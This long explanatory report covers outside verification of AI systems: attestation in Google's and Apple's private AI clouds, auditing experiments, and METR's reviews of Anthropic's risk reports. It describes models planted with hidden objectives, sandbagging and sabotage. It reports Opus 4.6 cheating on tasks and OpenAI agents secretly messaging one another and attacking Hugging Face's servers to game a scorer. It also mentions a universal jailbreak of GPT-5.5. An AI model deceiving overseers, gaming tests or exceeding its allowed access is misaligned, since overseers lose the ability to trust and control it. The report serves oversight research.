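The chip lists these hashes in a report and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and the company that runs the server cannot forge it.

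A **reproducible build** lets outsiders check which source code a hash corresponds to, since the hash alone doesn't show what the program does. The developer publishes the source code and sets up the build process so that the same code always produces exactly the same file. An outsider can then read the code, build the program and calculate the hash the server should report. If the developer has substituted a different program, the hashes won't match, and one person publishing the mismatch is enough to expose the substitution.

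Before sending any data, the user's device picks a random number and requests a report that includes it, which prevents the server from replaying an old report. The device sends the data only if the report's signature is valid and all its hashes match the expected ones.

Reproducible builds are a way to achieve build equivalence, which was also a problem for the British engineers who reviewed Huawei's telecoms equipment. Even with all four steps, users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because AMD and Intel keep their lowest layers of software private. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that current enclaves are typically impractical for models with several terabytes of weights. It also notes that enclaves offer limited protection against an expert with physical access to the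 machine.

### Who does the comparing

In the system that NCC reviewed, Google's own infrastructure compared the hashes. The phone encrypts its data so that only a particular private key can decrypt it. Google stores this key in a system called Keystore, which will use it for a frontend server only if the server presents a valid authorisation token. Borg Prime, the system that manages every task on Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. The phone therefore gets confirmation that Google's systems have approved the server, but does not directly verify what the server is running.

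Google also publishes a ledger with the digest of each application program its servers use, adding each digest before the program handles any traffic. If Google later gives an auditor a program and says it was in use in March, the auditor can compute the program's digest and look for it among the March entries. This would make it difficult for Google to swap in a cleaned-up version unnoticed.

But a member of the public can't learn what a program does from its digest alone, and a list of approved programs does not prove that one of them handled a particular request. Anderson and colleagues write that only Google, and auditors it grants access to, could check whether anyone had compromised the system's components. Even those auditors would have had trouble. Google's instructions did not explain how to confirm that the keys used to approve programs were the right ones, so the procedure would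 also have accepted a forger's keys. Some configuration files that affect security may have been missing from the ledger. One of the checking tools repeated any text it was given, and the consultants used this to make it display a fake approval. Google later told them it had fixed the tool.

Google described the ledger as a first step. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, to open more of its code and programs to inspection, and to pay researchers who found vulnerabilities in the service.

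### The power that Google keeps

In the NCC report's most important sentence, Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They explain that Google could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified frontend server, which would do its normal job while sending a copy of everything somewhere else. The relay would still hide internet addresses, but nothing else in the design would protect users.

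This would be very difficult for a rogue employee, who would have to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. Google manages each of them under procedures meant to stop any one person from doing so. Most insider leaks don't involve a whole company cooperating, so the protection is worth having. But some users worry more about a change of policy or a government order than about a dishonest technician. Anderson and colleagues discuss a case in which Google and a relay operator combine their records to find out who sent a request, and they think this would most likely happen because of a court order.

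They also argue that Google cannot avoid having this power. Gemini has to process the transcript in readable form on chips that Google designs, so Google could always build in a way to copy the data. Cryptographers know how to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but running a modern AI model this way would take millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks for which these methods are practical today.

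This argument is convincing about the TPUs but weaker about Borg Prime, because a different company could have checked the attestation reports. NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed Confidential Space, a Google product that lets organisations combine sensitive data, and found that having Intel verify the attestation removed the need for "implicit trust in Google". Intel could vouch for the chips in that review because they were its own. An outside verifier for Private AI Compute could not have ruled out a hidden flaw in the TPUs, but it could have made the fraudulent-token attack much harder to carry out in secret. Anderson and colleagues defend the choice of Borg Prime by arguing that Google already has well-developed procedures for protecting it.

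Little of this reached the public. Google's brief says that an outside firm checked the design and found that it met "strict privacy and security guidelines", but readers have to follow the link to find the firm's main reservation. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that Google "has no way of viewing users' data", a conclusion the reviewers had specifically declined to draw.

Still, NCC published a conclusion on launch day that contradicts its client's main slogan. Google either had no right to remove that conclusion or chose not to. NCC also wrote private reports for Google, which outsiders cannot compare with the published summary.

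### What Apple lets outsiders check

Apple introduced a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac, and Apple makes much the same privacy promise as Google. The main difference is who can check the service. Apple publishes the compiled programs its servers run, along with tools for studying them. An Apple device sends a request only to a server that can attest to running software listed in a public log.

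A researcher who doubts Apple's promise can download a program, check that its digest appears in the log, and search the program for ways it might store or leak data. Researchers in Apple's bug bounty programme can also access live servers in a special research mode. Someone who has only the NCC report on Google's system can do none of this. They learn that ten competent people reviewed part of the system in 2025 and were mostly satisfied, and they have to assume that Google has changed nothing important since.

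But NCC's consultants had some advantages over Apple's researchers. They could read private source code, which is far easier to understand than compiled programs, and they could question the engineers. They learned of the timing problem partly through an interview. A company could reasonably offer both kinds of review, since a hired firm can study the design in depth while the public keeps checking that the company still uses it.

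Apple could still defeat its own system, because it decides which software its devices accept. But it would have to list any malicious program in a public log, where a researcher might find it, so Apple would be more likely to be caught.

In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additional safeguards for servers that Apple does not own. The first is a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. The second is a requirement that technologies from at least two independent manufacturers verify the software of any component that could leak user data if compromised, so that no single manufacturer can fake the result. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), the layer of software beneath Apple's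 on these machines is open source. Google was therefore helping to give Apple's customers a degree of openness that it had not yet offered its own Pixel users.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to verify the software before sending any personal data, which would close the largest gap NCC described.

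The same announcement shows how quickly a review can go out of date. In 2025 the consultants considered users' data protected partly because the servers never stored it. Google now plans to keep an encrypted memory of each user on its servers so that an assistant can continue a conversation from one device to another. Only the user's devices will hold the keys, and an enclave will decrypt the memory briefly when the model needs it. This may well be safe, but its safety can't be judged from the 2025 review.

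Outsiders can automate some of the ongoing checks. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry of companies that run AI models in enclaves, re-checks each company's attestation evidence daily. Even so, an intermediary may drop a provider that uses attestation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts and waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many AI providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves.

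### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

Most AI products offer outsiders no attestation at all. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that when a developer publishes the results of a safety review, nobody outside can confirm that the system the reviewers tested is the one people are using. (Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, was helping with another release of X's recommendation code at the time.)

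OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found it to be the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had kept a comparable model, Mythos, from the public. OpenAI instead relied on safeguards meant to make GPT-5.5 refuse dangerous requests from anyone the company had not vetted.

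Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the Institute also tested those safeguards, and that its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards that works for many different requests, in six hours. OpenAI said that it then fixed the problem, and that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak in a separate round of testing it had organised with outsiders. But the Institute was unable to run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". Because OpenAI had changed the safeguards since the Institute's finding, the public had only the company's assurance about the ones it released.

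OpenAI may have been right. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards could be robust and that OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious use. Attestation could have shown that the safeguards protecting the public were the same ones OpenAI's testers had tried to break, but not whether they worked. To find that out, the Institute would still have needed enough time and access to attack them again.

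## Anthropic's auditing experiment: what different access lets reviewers find

When reviewers of a real product report no serious fault, nobody can tell whether they missed one. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. They can also compare the results of people given different levels of access. Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which Samuel Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

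### Planting the objective

The fault concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if users would not want it, and to hide this.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of this training and provides a copy of the model that anyone can download. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, film recommendations, and numbers with needless decimal places. Then they rewarded it for acting on all but five of these supposed preferences. The model acted on those five too, which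 suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. They also trained it to keep the aim secret when questioned. Secrecy itself served the aim, because according to the invented documents, reward models penalise any answer that admits to flaws in training.

### Four teams

Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model. None knew the objective or how the researchers had trained the model, and each had to identify any worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams received the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only exchange text with the model through an API, the interface that a developer's customers use. Only the three teams with the weights and data found the objective.

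The winners' methods included searching the training data, writing prompts to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which people can label with a topic or idea. The training data held the clearest evidence because it included the invented documents. A team that noticed the model recommending films for no reason could search the data for that habit and find a document that explained it.

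*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. The losing team in Anthropic's experiment was similarly limited.

### Weights, training data and plain questions

The game does not show whether the winners needed the weights, the training data or both, because all three winning teams had both. Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) offers some evidence. AI agents replayed the game with a chat window, a search tool for the training data and tools for reading the model's internals. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel agents, the success rate rose to 42%. They concluded that the search tool and the tools for reading the model's internals were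 both key to winning. They had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

Queries did reveal some information. Marks and colleagues report a follow-up in which people who already knew the answer had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward models' supposed preferences. When the model continued a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. But Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried both methods on their copy, which had been separately trained to be secretive, and learned almost nothing. How much a reviewer can learn from queries therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the model has been trained to keep secrets.

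*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) strengthens the case for showing reviewers the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. They then questioned each model in five ways, with 30 replies for each. No reply exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once the auditor knew the name, the most successful method on any of the main models exposed the loyalty in 17% of replies.

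Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. In the most diluted set, where about 3% of the conversations were harmful, the monitor gave its top rating to three conversations, one of which was a planted example. That would be enough to start an investigation. They warn that an attacker could write training data that such a monitor would not flag. They did not test white-box methods, so their results do not show whether access to the weights would have worked as well.

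### Would the architecture have helped?

A description of the model's architecture would probably not have helped any of the four teams. Planting the objective changed the model's weights but left its type, layers and size unchanged, so the description would have been the same before and after. The three teams with the weights needed to know how the layers fit together to read the activations, but they could work that out from the weights. The fourth team, which didn't have the weights, could have done almost nothing with the description.

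The same is true of *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test. It uses 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose architecture is public. The versions have 14 different hidden behaviours between them, but all 56 share the same architecture.

Knowing the product architecture is more useful, because it lets reviewers build tests that resemble real use. This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, and had it set up programming tasks that tempted a Claude model to cheat. Another AI model then compared each test with a record of real use and had to pick the real one. It mistook the test for real use 4.6% of the time without the extra material and 32.8%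 of the time with it. If it could not tell the two apart, it would be wrong 50% of the time.

The more realistic tests did not expose significantly more cheating. The model may cheat about as often whether or not it suspects a test, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise. Design material also helped little in stranger scenarios. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, rewriting the scenario raised the figure from near zero to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools raised it only to 19.3%.

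### When more access did not help

AuditBench tests which tools help an investigator most. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in AI models, including flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

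| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
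| Records of test conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

None of the white-box tools matched the best three black-box ones. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models given the stronger training against confessing.

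Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had useful evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Trying to make models more honest led some to confess to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false confessions. In another case, white-box access helped, but two black-box tools helped more. The agent noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of the two black-box tools.

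These results are weaker evidence against deep access than they look. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Much stronger models have since come out, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. None of the tools searched the training data, so AuditBench also does not test one of the two kinds of access that mattered most when agents replayed the 2025 game.

People can also struggle with extra evidence. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports on a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. A small team received five models. Two sandbagged, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the team. After 160 person-hours with the models' answers and activations, the team had classified only one model correctly.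 It had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, it raised its score to two out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

Deeper access produced better evidence in this game. A detector that read the activations correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but it also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding when to believe it. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer that only wants to measure a model's true abilities could use this method without determining whether the model had been sandbagging.

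In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. They trained small detectors with different amounts of each and tested them on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by up to 0.10, because the classifier's answers already contain the information the auditor wants. This supports Cen and Alur's 2024 view that auditing a hiring tool for discrimination requires little more than black-box access.

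The second task was to detect a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A detector given only the model's final yes or no did no better than guessing, however many queries it made, but it improved with access to the model's internals.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The researchers scored each detector from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating lies from honest replies. A detector given 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90. One given only 100 conversations and a single layer of activations scored 0.92, and further layers added 0.01 or less on average. A company reluctant to open its whole model could therefore show reviewers one layer and lose little of the benefit, at least for this task. But when the researchers tested their best-equipped detectors on kinds of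 lies absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, deeper access made the result worse, possibly because the detectors had learned details specific to the lies they trained on.

### What planted faults leave open

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a short, narrow round of training leaves traces that interpretability tools can detect, while a fault that develops over the whole of training might be more diffuse. On the other hand, the people who made the sandbagging models were trying to fool the investigators, which nobody does in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains that tools show on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

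A model may barely show the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that looks for hidden behaviour by retraining a limited part of a model. Before trying it on smaller versions of the AuditBench models, the researchers checked whether each of 13 showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model. Only seven did, and the method worked on all of them. An auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right about how that model usually behaves.

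The sample is also very small. Only one team in the 2025 game had to rely on queries, and a different team with the same access might have won. Its members also knew they were playing an auditing game, so they had good reason to keep looking. A reviewer of a real product has to decide when to stop, and loses credibility by raising false alarms. The sandbagging game included honest models to test for false alarms, and its team accused every one of them.

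Auditing went much better in a January 2026 game at Anthropic that also included honest models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs within two hours by reading conversations an automated auditor had held with them. He did not need the weights or the training data.

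The saboteurs, however, had not been trained to hide what they did, and one of them reasoned in writing about its secret goal. Even so, the automated auditor's summary identified only one of the three. The auditor had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but its summary averaged over thousands of conversations, which obscured them. Queries can evidently be enough when a fault is easy to see and somebody reads the answers closely. Anthropic was testing its own auditing methods and had an interest in a good result, though Treutlein and colleagues are open about how much easier they had made the task.

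### What 3,000 good answers prove

Suppose a reviewer with black-box access sends a popular assistant 3,000 queries, chosen to represent what its users ask, and sees no serious failure. If the assistant fails on a fraction p of all queries, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here it is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%.

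The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on no more than about one query in a thousand. If it answers 10 million queries a day, that limit allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the reviewer cannot tell from this test. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the reviewer would need 30 million queries without a failure, which is three days of the assistant's traffic.

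Even this limit depends on several assumptions. The queries have to be a random sample of real use, and the reviewer has to recognise every failure. The company must not change the assistant afterwards, and the assistant must not behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did. The calculation also assumes that users run into failures by accident at a steady rate, which is no longer true if an attacker finds a query that works and sends it repeatedly.

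Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They hope that a thorough understanding of a model's internal computations could one day provide evidence that a type of failure does not exist, though they call this an open challenge for large models. Inspection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some learning algorithms, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a fault that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the architecture, weights and training data.

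A reviewer who knows the product architecture can learn much more from the same 3,000 queries. Suppose the assistant can issue refunds, as Larkfield's can, and the reviewer is worried about wrong payments. The design documents show that only one query in a hundred reaches the refund tool, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such queries, too few to learn much about refunds. If the reviewer instead sends 3,000 typical refund requests and sees no wrong payment, the limit of 0.1% applies to the 100,000 requests that reach the tool each day. That means at most about 100 wrong payments a day, compared with a limit of 10,000 from the random sample.

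This works only if no other part of the product can pay out money, which the reviewer would have to check in the code.

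## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No practical number of queries can show that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore also writes risk reports, in which it argues from evidence that the risk from its models is low. An outside reviewer can check the argument step by step. In 2025 and 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed two of these reports and part of a third. Anthropic invited the reviews, and METR mentions no payment in its accounts of the process.

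### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later take on. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and a single danger, sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that help to cause a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, arguing that the models were unreliable at long tasks, could not dependably hide their reasoning on complex tasks, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

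According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that the model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next. This mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on reading the models' written reasoning, which would reveal much less about a model that could think at length without writing anything down. METR could therefore ask about this feature of the architecture without asking for the whole architecture.

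Anthropic's answers remain private. METR wanted to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

In one answer, Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the models' written reasoning. This matters because a model that is penalized for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn not to write them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. Cen and Alur predicted that companies would discover mistakes when they had to explain themselves to outsiders, and Anthropic did so here.

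Anthropic also asked METR whether the stated reasons for the redactions in the public version were fair, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions justified. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might recognise tests or pursue hidden aims without showing this in their written reasoning. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential material before publication, and made no changes.

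### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic published a second sabotage report in February 2026, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy, another internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it raised two major objections.

METR's first objection was that Opus 4.6 might behave well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had not studied this in enough depth. METR also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked both models in the same way. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

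Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught.

After reading METR's draft, Anthropic revised its report. METR then published a second review alongside the first. In the second review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones but kept both major objections.

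Anthropic had more control over this review than over the pilot. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. In future reviews, METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact material but not block publication.

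### Anthropic's argument about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, was the first under a new version of the company's voluntary safety policy. It covers sabotage, automated research and two kinds of risk from chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the five pages on automated research. The danger is that AI could speed up work in a field such as weapons or AI itself enough to upset the balance of power or cause people to lose control of the technology. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 and its weaker models "very low".

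The table breaks the argument into steps and gives the verdicts in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Step | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI research is an early indicator of what a model could automate in other dangerous fields | Probably right, but Anthropic gives no explicit argument for it |
| 2 | Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, even with better tools | The survey is too weak to establish this |
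| 3 | Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to fully automating research in key fields | Agrees, but relies substantially on other evidence |
| 4 | This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain |
| 5 | The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Agrees, but the report's evidence is inadequate |

Step 2 depended on the survey because Anthropic's tests had become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 cutoff for ruling out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that its concrete tests were making it harder to show that the model fell short of that level.

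In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR counts this as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one, which seems right, because surveying more employees with the same options would not have distinguished between those two views.

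METR also thought the wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input to "ruling out or in" a level of ability that would call for stricter safeguards. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's earlier trials with programmers had already led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

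At first, three of the 16 employees thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to these five, whose answers implied higher risk, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But METR (2026) found that one of the five never answered the question directly and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

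Step 4 would have failed even with a perfect survey. METR describes an AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people still choose the overall direction. Such an AI has not fully automated research, but it could still make progress dangerously fast. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this objection, because the threshold it quotes at the end of the same section includes models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that fully automate it.

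METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. Anthropic's private material, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, helped but was not enough. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field.

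That last reason was available only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it supports a judgement made in the spring but could not have supported the decision to release in February. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### What the updated review changed

METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April 2026 and published both on 8 May. The original covers the report as Anthropic had published it. The updated version takes account of two corrections METR expected Anthropic to make: explaining that one employee had never answered directly, and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey asked about. In that version, METR removed one significant issue and one minor one, and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its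 evidence. METR still concluded that the evidence was inadequate and kept its other criticisms of the reasoning.

METR recommends that people read the original. Publishing both versions keeps the mistake on record even though Anthropic corrected it. This is an improvement on the pilot, in which METR published only the final version of its review. That version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Readers can see that Anthropic dealt with many criticisms, but not what most of them were.

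### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic corrected some of its wording but does not appear to have published a reply to METR's objections to its reasoning in steps 1 and 4.

Anthropic changed its rules on outside review on 29 April, two days after receiving the finished reviews. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. The company's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) does not link the change to METR's criticism.

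The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises future reviewers more freedom than METR had. They must not disclose confidential details such as model architecture, cost and size, but may publish anything else, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They must also have no financial interest in the company.

However, unless the Trust asks for one, the policy requires a full review only when a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It had concluded that Opus 4.6 had not, so this rule would not have required the review that found Anthropic's argument inadequate.

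In February, METR had found that Anthropic did not address the possibility that AI might speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, did address it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic's own threshold already called for such an estimate. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust had not used its new power to request a review of the August report.

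### Relying on the company's evidence

Readers of METR's review learn that a well-informed critic agrees with Anthropic that the risk is "very low" but rejects the company's argument for this, which they could not learn from Anthropic's summary alone. They can also look at the survey question and decide who is right. A certificate or a simple pass would have hidden the disagreement, because METR would presumably have passed Opus 4.6.

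METR worked mostly from evidence that Anthropic had selected. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the transparency that risk reports add but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In the pilot, for example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer models.

A reviewer who relies on a company's account will also miss what the company does not know. Anthropic later corrected the February report because its filters for dangerous biological content had been off for 133 million contractor chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company searched the chats and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said it now considered other such gaps more likely. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons.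 Even if it had, it could have found the reasoning sound and still missed the gap, unless it had tested the filters or inspected the system's records.

METR also had no power to make Anthropic adopt its recommendations, which were a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. They receive any available outside review but do not have to wait for one or follow it.

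METR has also written its own risk assessment. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part. This let METR choose the questions, though it still needed the companies' cooperation to answer them.

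## The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports mainly by checking arguments Anthropic had already written. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices to read the raw records of what its AI agents had done.

OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible to solve. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them left messages for one another in an internal system that supplied them with software. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers. They were mainly looking for clues about how an automated scorer would mark their work.

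### Six days on site

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was on contract to METR. On 26 August they published their findings and the terms of their access to OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

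OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then had them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

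By the end, the investigators had copies of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. They used these to answer seven questions, including how the agents collaborated and why the agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned tasks.

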